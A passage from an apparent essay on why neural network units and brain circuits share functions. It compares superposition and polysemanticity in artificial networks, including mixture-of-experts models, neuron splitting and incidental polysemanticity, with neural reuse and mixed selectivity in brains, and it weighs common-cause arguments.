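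With 200 units, every pair gets two and no pair shares. With 150, the best allocation gives one unit to each pair and a second unit to 50 of them. Another unit would then reduce the loss by 0.004, so the limit acts like a penalty of 0.004 per unit, which economists call a shadow price. With 100 units, every pair shares, as it would under any penalty between 0.004 and 0.076. With 60 units, the network drops 40 pairs, the other 60 share, and the shadow price is 0.076.

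A fixed limit on units and a constant penalty per unit have different effects when there is more to represent. If another 100 pairs are added to the layer with 150 units, the implied penalty per unit rises from 0.004 to 0.076. No pair has two units to itself any more, and the network drops 50 pairs. If each unit instead had a constant penalty of 0.02, all 200 pairs would share units, as the first 100 did, and the number of units would double.

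Training usually doesn't penalize activity in an artificial network either, since the standard loss counts only errors. The range in which sharing is best is widest when *e* is zero, running from 0.005 to 0.095 in the example. In a brain, however, activity uses energy, and there may also be something like a hard limit on units in the short term, because an adult cortex cannot add many neurons.

A network of fixed width cannot respond to a penalty on activity by adding units. Elhage and colleagues report that penalising the total size of the activity removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as removing the features whose importance is below a certain threshold, especially those that do not line up with single units. The calculation would lead us to expect this, because a feature is not worth representing if the penalty for activating a unit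 is greater than the loss from leaving the feature out.

### When only active units cost anything

Elhage and colleagues note that an ordinary, dense layer computes every unit's value on every input, even when that value is zero. Silent units therefore take as much computation as active ones. Superposition makes sense under these conditions because it represents more features with the same amount of computation.

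A *mixture-of-experts* network divides a layer into blocks of units, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few experts to run on each input. Units for German, for example, do not need to run on French text. The network can therefore have many more units for the same amount of arithmetic, as long as the units it needs together are in the same blocks.

Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case of a network that does arithmetic only for active units. Splitting a polysemantic unit into one unit per feature would then require no extra arithmetic, except on inputs where several of its features occur together and would have interfered in the shared unit. They conclude that superposition would probably not be optimal in such a network, and they predict less of it in mixture-of-experts networks. Their preliminary comparisons suggested that superposition becomes as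 good as dedicated units when features are extremely rare.

The two-feature calculation reproduces both parts of this when *c* is zero. Sharing then costs 1 − *p* + *p*/*e* times as much as two dedicated units. With *e* at 0.2, the ratio is 1.2 if features are present in 5% of inputs and 1.004 if they are present in 0.1%. Dedicated units always cost less if *e* is below 1, but for very rare features the difference is so small that training might not find the dedicated solution, and even a tiny cost per unit would make sharing better. Inactive experts do have such a cost in practice because they take up memory.

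Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the mixture-of-experts prediction, but two other papers are relevant. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extended the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to a mixture of experts with a trained router. One experiment used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model used all 20 dimensions on every input. The mixture-of-experts models divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and activated a fifth to a quarter of the experts on each input.

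The dense model stored the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts rose, and the mixture-of-experts models tended to stop near one feature per dimension, where superposition is unnecessary. This looks like the predicted effect, but the dense model also had a lower loss at every level of feature rarity, by a margin that narrowed with more experts. Because all the models had the same total number of dimensions, the mixture-of-experts models used only four or five on each input, whereas the prediction assumed that they would have more units than a dense model with the same amount of arithmetic.

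In another experiment, which comes closer to that assumption, Chaudhari and colleagues kept the size of the active part constant and added experts, with one active at a time. The models had only two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert. As experts were added, the average loss fell, and the experts that behaved least like the dense model had much less superposition. The boundaries between dropping, sharing and dedicating, which Elhage and colleagues had found to be sharp in dense models, also became gradual.

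The toy router has the advantage of reading the features directly, before any compression. In a language model, the router receives only the layer's activity, in which the features may already overlap. Even so, superposition remained in larger versions of the toy model. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions, which is enough for one dimension per feature. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent any feature cleanly.

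In theory, a mixture of experts can avoid superposition entirely if the number of features present at once is limited. It needs one expert for every possible combination of features, with enough dimensions to represent that combination. For 100 features with up to five present, this means about 75 million experts. The experts would do little arithmetic, but storing them would take an enormous amount of memory, and the router would have to choose among all of them. Inactive units therefore matter because they still take up memory and add to the router's work.

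### Experts in real language models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept from the activity of a set of units, which they increased from 1 to 64. A concept is concentrated in one unit if that unit is enough to detect it, and is probably spread out if the probe needs many.

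Probes on a single unit did much better in the mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with a similar number of active weights. The advantage shrank as the probes used more units. Probes also did better in OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights at a time, than in a dense model with 7 billion, so OLMoE's larger total number of weights is unlikely to explain the result. Probes tended to do better in models that activated a smaller share of their experts. They did less well in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than in a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

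This fits the prediction, but two choices in the method favour the mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues tried every layer and every expert and kept the best result, so a model with many experts had more places to find a good unit. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They balanced the positive and negative examples before this filtering, which may have removed many of the negative ones. If 90% of the remaining tokens contained the concept, a probe that always answered yes would score about 0.95 out of 1 on their accuracy measure, the F1 score, unless the examples were balanced again.

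The filtering is defensible for studying how an expert represents the inputs it receives. It makes the comparison less useful for judging how much sharing there is in the whole model, because the routing already helps identify the concept. Each probe also tests a unit for one chosen concept, and the unit may respond to others that were not tested. The probes do not measure the overlap between feature directions either, so superposition could differ more or less than these scores suggest.

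Sharing may also reappear at a larger scale. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that an expert usually specialises in several unrelated domains, and calls this the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Both could be partly right, since an expert might carry out several narrow tasks in different domains.

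Some sharing among experts would not be surprising given resource limits, because the number of experts is a hard limit, just like the width of a dense layer. If there are more kinds of specialised work than experts, the network is short of experts instead of units, and one expert has to do several kinds of work. If those kinds rarely occur together, the expert's units can still be easy to interpret on any one input.

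### More units with the same number of connections

Another way to test the unit cost is to hold the number of connections constant and vary the number of units. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) does this by splitting trained neurons into several smaller ones, each of which receives a separate part of the original neuron's inputs. The new neurons need more connections to the output, so the researchers remove the smallest weights until the network has as many nonzero weights as before. They then continue training the split network and compare it with the original, which gets the same amount of training.

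One of their tasks shows why this could help. The input is 32 on/off values in eight groups of four, and the network has to decide whether at least one group has all four values on. A unit can check one group by adding up its values and becoming active only when the sum reaches four. If a unit adds up two groups, it cannot distinguish four values on in one group from two on in each.

In a network with eight hidden neurons, splitting each neuron into two raised accuracy from 78.7% to 99.4% when the researchers kept the members of each group together, but to only 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. A random split can help because it rarely leaves two whole groups on the same new neuron. That would require all eight inputs to go to the same half, which happens in 1 case out of 128. But a random split also keeps all four inputs of a single group together in only 1 case out of 8. With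 eight original neurons, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them keeps a given group together, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods.

The gain was largest when there were few neurons relative to the number of groups, and it shrank as the original network got wider. When the researchers instead added more groups to an eight-neuron network, the gain rose and then levelled off at about 16 groups, apparently because there were too many features for the neurons even after splitting. On these tasks, splitting also increased feature capacity, and these increases correlated with the gains in accuracy.

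Kong and colleagues found similar gains in image classifiers, but random splits worked about as well as splits based on the estimated features, so the method for estimating the features was probably poor. On one task, a 32-neuron classifier split four ways matched an ordinary one with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Adding neurons was not enough by itself, since a control network with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse than the split networks.

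These results agree with those from the sparse language models in the previous section, where adding units without adding connections also reduced sharing. Connection costs give little reason to put unrelated features on the same unit. In the task with groups of four, a unit shared by two groups needs eight input connections and one output connection, while two dedicated units need the same eight inputs and two outputs. Sharing saves one connection out of ten but introduces errors.

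When there are many features, sharing units can take more connections than giving each feature its own unit. Shi and colleagues point out that reading *d* features from a layer of *m* units with a single linear map takes *md* weights. For a million features in a thousand units, that is a billion weights. With a dedicated unit for each feature, reading them takes only a million weights, but the layer needs a thousand times as many units. Superposition saves units but uses more connections, so whether it saves resources overall depends on how much each unit and each connection uses.

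### When energy costs separate features

Some theoretical work goes further and finds that minimizing energy use favors neurons with a single purpose. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) consider a population of neurons that has to represent several independent factors, such as an animal's location and its position relative to an object. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline, and cannot be negative. Energy use is measured as the average squared activity. They prove that if the population's total variance is fixed, which prevents it from saving energy by representing nothing, energy use is lowest when each neuron responds to at most one factor.

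A neuron that mixes two factors can use more energy than one that follows a single factor, because it needs a higher baseline to keep its activity above zero. Suppose two factors vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows one of them needs a baseline of 1. A neuron with activity 0.8 times the first factor minus 0.6 times the second can fall to −1.4, so it needs a baseline of 1.4. Both signals have a variance of ⅓, but the average squared activity, which measures energy use here, is ⅓ + 1 = 1.33 for the first neuron and ⅓ + 1.96 = 2.29 for the second, or 72% more.

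A second theorem covers a population that receives only mixtures of the factors and has to allow exact predictions of those mixtures. Under certain conditions, the population again uses the least energy when each neuron responds to one factor, even though every input is a mixture. One condition is that the connections reading from the population have a fixed total strength. The published theorem omitted this condition and one other, and Whittington and colleagues later added a correction and a counterexample.

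In simulations, networks trained on six independent factors developed specialised units when activity had to stay positive and both activity and connection strength were penalised. Removing any one of these three constraints left units that mixed factors. Penalties that only made activity sparser did not separate the factors. When the inputs were distorted in a way the network had to undo, the early layers mixed factors and the later ones separated them.

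*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses this result to explain why the brain has cell types with distinct roles. Grid cells, for example, represent an animal's location, while object-vector cells represent its position relative to objects. Whittington and colleagues argue that this division should appear when objects' locations vary between settings, because the animal's location and its position relative to objects are then independent. If objects are always in the same places, the animal's location predicts its position relative to them, and the theory allows neurons to mix the two.

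These models assume at least as many neurons as factors and penalize a neuron only when it is active. They therefore match the case in which *c* is zero, where dedicated units were better than sharing. Unlike the earlier calculation, they square the activity, but neither approach gives a reason why penalizing activity alone would make unrelated features share neurons.

The preference for single-purpose neurons is also much weaker for rare, nonnegative features, the kind that cause superposition in the toy models. The factors in the proof are always present and take both positive and negative values, so a mixed neuron has to raise its baseline. A neuron that responds to two rare features with positive weights needs no baseline. Its average squared activity exceeds that of separate neurons with the same total variance only because the features sometimes coincide. If each feature is present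 in a fraction *p* of inputs, the increase is at most a fraction *p*, or 5% when *p* is 0.05. Even a small unit cost could therefore outweigh the energy saved by keeping rare features apart.

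## Sharing that occurs without any shortage

The calculations in the previous section assume that a system ends up with the most efficient arrangement. But units and circuits can also come to share functions when sharing saves no resources. Chance can put two features on one unit early in training, evolution can give an old circuit a new function, and some computations need units that combine several variables. If these causes are common, polysemantic units and multi-purpose brain areas are weak evidence that resources were scarce.

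### Features that collide by chance

Small networks can develop polysemantic units even when they have enough units to give every feature its own, as Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed. They call this incidental polysemanticity. The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens in a variant of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The network has *n* features and at least as many units, *m*, and each training input contains exactly one feature at strength 1. The loss is

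Σᵢ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ Σₖ |*w*ᵢₖ|

where *w*ᵢₖ is the weight that connects feature *i* to unit *k*. The first sum pushes each direction towards length 1, and the second pushes apart directions that overlap positively. The third is a penalty on activity, which pushes every weight towards zero with the same strength, λ.

Training starts from random weights, so each feature is at first spread over all the units. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the size of each weight changes at the rate

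(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²) × |*w*ᵢₖ| − λ

The upward push is proportional to the weight's size, but the downward push is the same for all weights. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.01, this threshold is 0.02 when the squared length of the direction is 0.5, and 0.1 when it is 0.9. As the direction approaches its full length, the threshold rises and eliminates weights until only one is left. The remaining weight usually belongs to the unit that had the largest weight at the start.

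In a layer of *m* units, any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both lose the unit. If they have opposite signs, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features can stay. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about *n*²/(4*m*). For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The researchers' results for networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units followed this formula fairly closely.

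Training does not separate such a pair later because the first small step away from sharing raises the loss, even if the two features sometimes occur together and a separate unit would be better. Suppose the first feature has direction (1, 0), the second has (−1, 0), and the second unit is free. Turning the second direction by 5 degrees towards the free unit raises the sum of its absolute weights from 1 to 1.083, but reduces the size of the overlap only from 1 to 0.996. For small turns, the penalty grows in proportion to the angle, while any benefit from less overlap grows with the square of the angle.

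A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on training inputs that never contain two features at once. The reader expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but thought their assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The calculation above supports them only for pairs that have already formed. Features occurring together might still prevent pairs from forming early in training, when each feature is spread over many units.

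The model is also limited by its penalty on activity, which modern networks seldom use. Without the penalty, the model would not favour the individual units over any other set of perpendicular directions, and every unit would respond a little to every feature. In the later paper, Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the units can also produce incidental polysemanticity, so the mechanism does not depend entirely on the penalty.

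The two features in each accidental pair point in exactly opposite directions, so each has a feature capacity of ½ even though other dimensions are unused. The pair is in superposition by Shi and colleagues' definition, because the directions overlap and one decoder can read both features, but the layer does not meet the criterion of having more features than dimensions. Overlapping directions alone therefore do not show that a network was short of dimensions.

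Sharing caused by a shortage should end once a layer has as many dimensions as features, but accidental sharing should fade more slowly as units are added. With 1,000 features, the formula predicts about 250 shared units in a layer of 1,000, 25 in a layer of 10,000 and one in a layer of 250,000. To avoid adding so many units, the researchers suggest copying a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature.

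Kong and colleagues split neurons and found that accuracy rose. In the incidental model, similarly separating two features that share a unit would not reduce the reconstruction error, because the network already reads both features correctly. Kong and colleagues' gains on tasks with groups of inputs therefore suggest that those units were overloaded, not just that chance had assigned two features to one unit.

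### One active unit at a time

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a more surprising case, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to build language models without superposition by limiting how many units could be active at once. In the most extreme version, only one unit was active at a time. This rules out superposition, which needs patterns across several units, but individual units still responded to unrelated things.

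Their explanation depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Suppose each input contains exactly one of four features, A to D, and each feature predicts a different next token. The network has a single unit that is either on or off. If the unit is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. If the unit is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two.

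Bricken and colleagues calculate the cross-entropy when all four features are equally common. The table adds the squared error and a case in which A appears in 34% of inputs and each of the others in 22%.

| The unit is on for | Cross-entropy, equally common | Squared error, equally common | Cross-entropy, A more common | Squared error, A more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
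| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Cross-entropy is lower with the polysemantic unit in both cases. Squared error is the same with either unit when the features are equally common, and lower with the dedicated unit when A is more common. Bricken and colleagues make the same general point about squared error and conclude that changing a network's design will not produce language models in which each unit has only one meaning.

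The cross-entropy result follows from the entropy formula used earlier for neurons. With *N* equally common features and a unit that is on for *k* of them, the loss is ln *N* − *H*(*k*/*N*), where *H* is the entropy of the unit's state in natural logarithms. The loss is lowest when the unit is on half the time, because it then conveys the most information about the next token. With 100 features, the loss is 4.55 for a unit dedicated to one feature and 3.91 for a unit that is on for 50.

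This case does involve a shortage, because one on/off unit has only two states, too few to distinguish four features. If the layer had four units, the network could give each feature its own and predict every token perfectly. The scarce resource is distinguishable states rather than dimensions, since a single number of high enough precision could distinguish all four features. This shortage would be severe in a language model, where the number of different contexts is enormous.

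This kind of sharing also loses information. In the toy models, a later layer can usually recover which of the features on a shared unit is present. Here it cannot, because the unit is in the same state for A as for B. Testing whether the features can be recovered would therefore distinguish this case from superposition, even though examining the unit alone would show the same mixture of responses in both cases.

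According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Anthropic reported in January 2024 that forcing a one-layer language model to have sparse activity can lead it to represent information nonlinearly, so that a feature no longer corresponds to a fixed direction. Having fewer active units may therefore change how the network stores features without giving each unit a single meaning.

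### Units that only look shared

A comment on the same essay gives the example of a network that uses one direction to track the entropy of a physical system. An observer who knows little about thermodynamics would notice that the direction becomes more active both when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, and would probably call it polysemantic, although it has a single meaning.

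Computing a product produces a similar mixture. A layer that has to multiply two inputs can use the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

Some of its units then respond to *x* + *y* and others to *x* − *y*. A unit that follows *x* + *y* becomes active when either input is large, so it seems to have two meanings, even though there are only two inputs and the two combinations correspond to perpendicular directions, as in the rotated code for French and dogs. Unlike that rotation, this one is useful. Giving *x* and *y* a unit each would save nothing and would make the product harder to compute.

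Language adds a further problem, because one word can have several meanings. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be responding only to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity confuse such units with units that respond to unrelated concepts, since earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a unit share a word form. Earlier research found that language models group words in context by their identity before their meaning.

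Examples that strongly activate a unit can also mislead in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and others (2021), who found coherent patterns about equally often in the inputs that most strongly activated trained neurons and in those that most strongly activated random directions. So a list of two or three apparent meanings is weak evidence about what a unit does, and even weaker evidence about why.

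### Old circuits and spare copies

Brains start from circuits inherited from their ancestors, much as artificial networks start from random weights. In Anderson's theory, evolution puts these circuits to new uses, a process called exaptation, whether or not resources are scarce.

In a single species, this explanation is hard to distinguish from scarcity, because both predict areas with several uses. Their predictions differ more clearly for what happens after a shortage ends. If scarcity maintains sharing, functions that used to share a circuit should gradually separate in a lineage whose brain grows while its range of behaviours stays about the same. If history explains the sharing, the functions may stay together for as long as the arrangement works, just as two features can stay on one unit after training has put them there.

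Duplicate circuits are one way that functions might separate, and they bear on an old objection to reuse. Brain damage sometimes removes one ability and leaves another intact (a dissociation). This seems to show that abilities have their own circuits, since damage to a shared circuit should impair every ability that uses it. Zerilli, in *Neural Redundancy and Its Relation to Neural Reuse*, takes dissociations seriously but argues that neural redundancy explains them better than the traditional view of the mind as a set of separate modules.

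Suppose two abilities use the same kind of circuit and the brain has two copies of it. If each ability relies mainly on its own copy, damage to one copy impairs one ability, and a clinician would see a dissociation even though both abilities use the same operation. If both abilities can use either copy, damage to one copy may have little effect.

Redundancy could also make reuse easier. Changing a circuit with a vital function to suit a new task is risky, but if there is a second copy, one can change while the other keeps performing the original function. If so, new uses should appear more often where the brain has tissue to spare, which is the opposite of what a scarcity explanation predicts.

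But when a spare copy of a circuit takes over a new task, the two copies perform the same operation for different tasks in separate tissue. This can count in favor of the theory of reuse, because evolution found a new use for an old design. It does not support premise 1, because the brain is maintaining two circuits where one might have been enough. In imaging, the copies could easily look like one shared circuit if they lie close together, as the language-selective and general-purpose regions within Broca's area do.

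### How mixing makes decisions easier to read

Neuroscientists usually explain mixed selectivity by what it allows a brain to compute. In the task with a goal and two buttons, pure or linearly mixed neurons place the four possible situations at four points in a plane, and no straight line separates the situations in which button A is correct from the others. A neuron that is active only when both variables are 1 moves one of the four points out of the plane. The quantity

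*g* + *o* − 2 × (*g* and *o*)

is then 0 when button A is correct and 1 when button B is, so a later neuron can choose the button by applying a threshold to a weighted sum.

The dimensionality of the activity is the number of dimensions it occupies across all situations. Higher dimensionality allows more decisions to be read out in this simple way, where a decision is any rule that divides the possible situations into two groups. The table compares a code that gives each on/off variable its own neuron with a code that has the highest possible dimensionality.

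| On/off variables | Situations | Possible decisions | Readable from separate variables | Neurons needed to read all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 15 |

If each of four variables has its own neuron, a single weighted sum and threshold can make less than 3% of the possible decisions. Making all of them readable in this way takes at least 15 neurons. Mixing for flexibility therefore uses more neurons than there are variables, whereas superposition fits more features into fewer units, although both produce neurons that respond to several things.

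The best-known evidence comes from Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* reports that, in this study, populations of neurons had higher dimensionality when the neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of conditions than when they responded to single conditions or linear mixtures. Shi and colleagues add that the estimated dimensionality of the recorded activity reached its maximum possible value, while that of simulated neurons with pure selectivity and matching noise did not. This result required enlarging the recorded population by resampling, so it depends on how well the resampled neurons represent real ones.

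Recordings differ in how much of this mixing they show. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, reports that linear mixing appears only marginally in recordings. In a task where monkeys compared numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found neurons with combined responses alongside others that responded only to number, to the order of the numbers or to the decision. These findings are compatible if many neurons have a single preference and a minority mix several, but they are harder to reconcile with the view of Tye and colleagues that pure selectivity is the exception.

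### Reliability and its price

Mixing can also protect information from noise. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) compared mixed and pure codes that used the same number of spikes and found that the mixed codes often made far fewer errors.

For example, an animal may have to represent a location and a colour, each with ten possible values. In the pure code, every value has its own neuron, so there are 20 neurons, and two are active at a time, each at level 1. In the mixed code, every combination has its own neuron, so there are 100 neurons, and one is active at a time, at level 1.41. The total squared activity, used earlier as a measure of energy, is 2 in both codes.

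Two stimuli with the same location and different colours produce patterns 1.41 apart in the pure code and 2 apart in the mixed code, so noise is less likely to cause confusion between them in the mixed code. Suppose each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a decoder chooses the stimulus whose pattern is closest to the observed activity. Adding up the chances of confusing a stimulus with each of the 99 others gives an error rate of at most about 4.5% for the pure code and 0.3% for the mixed code.

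The mixed code achieves this with five times as many neurons. If silent neurons also use a significant amount of energy, the extra 80 could use more than the added reliability is worth. A tight limit on energy for spikes can therefore favour mixed selectivity, but a shortage of neurons favours the pure code in this example. This fits Levy and Baxter's formula, in which spikes that use a lot of energy lead to larger, less active populations.

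A linear decoder recovers a single variable less accurately from the mixed code than from the pure code. To tell whether the colour is red, it has to add up the activity of the ten neurons that each combine red with one location, which also adds up their noise. With the threshold halfway between the two expected values, it makes a mistake about 19% of the time, compared with 2% for the pure code, where it needs only the neuron for red. A decoder that first looks for the most active neuron avoids most of this loss of accuracy, so the size of the loss depends on the decoder, as it did for features in superposition.

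The example also helps reconcile two claims about mixed selectivity. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes it as a way to represent several variables with minimal interference between them. In the mixed code above, the sum for red indeed has the same average at every location, so there is no interference, although there is more noise.

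Orhan and Ma (2015) used a different model to study how well mixed stimuli can be recovered. According to Shi and colleagues, each neuron's response in that model is a weighted average of its responses to two stimuli, with no negative weights. Mixing made the two stimuli harder to recover separately, and in numerical comparisons it did more harm than halving the neurons' gain or doubling their variability relative to the mean. Orhan and Ma suggest, but did not derive, that mixing may suit tasks that need some function of the stimuli instead of the stimuli themselves. The button task is a good example.

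Their finding does not directly apply to the toy models of superposition. Every stimulus in their model has a value on every trial, and their estimators exclude the ReLU with a negative bias, so the model lacks both the rare features and the decoder that keep the error from superposition small.

### Mixed selectivity from random connections

Even where mixing is useful, it may have arisen for another reason. A neuron with random inputs from neurons that represent different variables will usually respond to some combination of them. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* examined a reservoir network of 1,000 simulated neurons, in which the internal connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the connections that read the network's activity. Across 30 simulations, 99.9% of the neurons showed mixed selectivity for an animal's choice and the phase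 of the task.

That figure comes from testing whether the effect of choice depended significantly on the phase, and in a simulation even a weak dependence can be statistically significant. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the neurons mixed the two variables. But it does show that a network can have mixed selectivity throughout without anything having selected for it. This would be the brain's counterpart to incidental polysemanticity.

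Random connections do not seem to be the whole explanation. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared models with fixed random inputs to prefrontal recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two images. The models explained only part of the mixed selectivity in the data. The match improved when the researchers rewired the network using a rule based on Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. So the mixing in prefrontal cortex may begin by chance and then change with experience, and usefulness could affect which mixtures persist.

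### Tests that separate the explanations

The clearest sign that sharing was necessary is that a decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. Sharing that arises from chance or flexibility doesn't require this. Features are hard to count in a trained network because we don't know what they are, so experiments that change the network are also useful. The table lists the results we would expect from the mechanisms above.

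| Change or measurement | Sharing from a shortage | Sharing by chance | Mixing for a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again with more units | Ends when dimensions match features | Declines gradually, in proportion to 1/*m* | Remains, because the task still needs combinations |
| Measure overlap between feature directions | Many overlapping directions | Pairs of opposite directions, with dimensions left unused | Overlap is not required |
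| Split a shared unit and keep training | Loss falls | Functions may separate, but loss hardly changes | Separating the variables makes performance worse |
| Train again from new random weights | Rare, less important features share first | Different, unrelated features collide | Similar combinations return |

The first test requires training the network from scratch. Adding units to a trained network leaves existing pairs in place, because small steps away from an accidental pair raise the loss. Sharing could therefore persist after such a change even if it were no longer necessary.

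Shortage and chance can also act in the same layer. Suppose a layer of 256 units keeps 300 features, with each feature on one unit and at most two features on any unit. At least 44 units must be shared. If 90 are shared, that is 46 more than the shortage requires. Someone who only counted polysemantic units would attribute all 90 to the shortage.

The equivalent tests are harder in a brain because an experimenter cannot add neurons and repeat development. Prefrontal cortex has far more neurons than a laboratory task has variables, so a shortage of neurons for that task probably doesn't explain why they mix the variables. But the same neurons also serve everything else the animal does, which involves an unknown number of features. A more practical test is to change what the task requires. If neurons mix variables because a decision depends on their combination, mixing should increase when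 an animal learns such a task and decrease when it learns to treat the variables separately. If the mixing comes from random connections, it should be present before training and depend much less on the task's rule.

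## What a common cause could mean for brains and networks

According to Premise 3, neural reuse and superposition are cases of one principle, which predicts when sharing occurs. People who find this plausible may interpret it in different ways. They may think that one past event or process produced both kinds of sharing, or that the same kind of cause produced each separately. Others may think that brains and networks solve the same optimisation problem, or only that the same equations describe both. Evidence for one of these readings often doesn't support the others.

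### One shared history

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a strict account of common causes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020). He held that if two events occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event causes both. Once we know whether that earlier event occurred, learning about one of the two tells us nothing more about the other.

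In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose their food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill on 80% of those nights and 10% of the others. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%.

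The first artificial networks were simplified models of nerve cells. The sharing in Elhage and colleagues' toy models depended on the ReLU, which resembles a neuron's firing threshold. But the same ReLU networks dropped features that were often present, so the design inherited from nerve cells cannot explain when sharing occurs.

Reichenbach's principle also requires more than a shared origin and a resemblance. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both descend from a Moorish dish, but according to the Encyclopedia they are not a case of the principle, because the example involves no probabilities. Premise 3 has the same problem if it is only the claim that brains share parts and networks do too.

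Linguists get stronger evidence from patterns of correspondence. Latin *du* regularly matches Armenian *erk*, which is evidence of common descent even though the sounds are nothing alike. A comparable pattern for brains and networks would be the same pairs of features sharing units in both. Suppose 5% of all pairs share units in a brain area and 5% do in a network. If the two sets of pairs were unrelated, about 0.25% of pairs would share units in both, and a much higher figure would need an explanation. The test requires a list of features for both systems, which nobody has.

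Similar trends would be weaker evidence of a common cause. If sharing fell with size in both brains and networks, the two trends would be correlated whatever the reason for each. For example, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, but nobody thinks they have a common cause.

### The same kind of cause, acting twice

Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes another of Reichenbach's examples, in which both lamps in a room go out at once and we look for a blown fuse. If two lamps in different cities go out because their bulbs wore out, the same explanation applies to both, though no single event connects them. The common-cause argument is most naturally read in this second way, since its first two premises each describe a shortage.

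"Shortage" may be too broad to count as one kind of cause, though, because different shortages have different remedies and effects. Wider layers relieve a network's shortage of dimensions, but extra food would not immediately give a brain more neurons. In the earlier calculation, a high penalty on units favoured sharing, but a high penalty on activity favoured dropping features. The common cause would therefore have to be something narrower, such as the penalty for adding one more unit. In a network that penalty comes from the fixed width, and in a brain it comes from the energy and space that a silent neuron takes up.

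### The same problem or the same equations

Birds and bats evolved wings separately, and their wings are similar because both have to generate lift, although the bones inside come from a common ancestor, so some of the similarity is inherited. Similarly, natural selection, development and learning shape a brain, while gradient descent shapes a network, but both processes might push toward the best way to represent many features with limited resources.

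A weaker possibility is that the two share only their mathematics. A weight on a spring and the charge in an electrical circuit can oscillate according to the same equation, although springs have no influence on circuits. Physicists use the term "universality class" for a set of systems that behave alike despite their physical differences. According to *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, modellers often explain a pattern by building a very simple model that belongs to the same class as the real systems.

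Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a minimal model explains because there is an account of why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) replies that the features a model shares with its targets are enough to explain its success. On either view, anyone using a toy network to explain a brain has to check which differences matter. At least one seems to matter, since sharing was best over a narrower range of costs when units could not go negative.

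Mathematics explains part of the similarity, since any system that represents more features than it has dimensions has some interference. But it does not explain why a system would keep an extra feature instead of dropping it.

### Sparse data as a rival common cause

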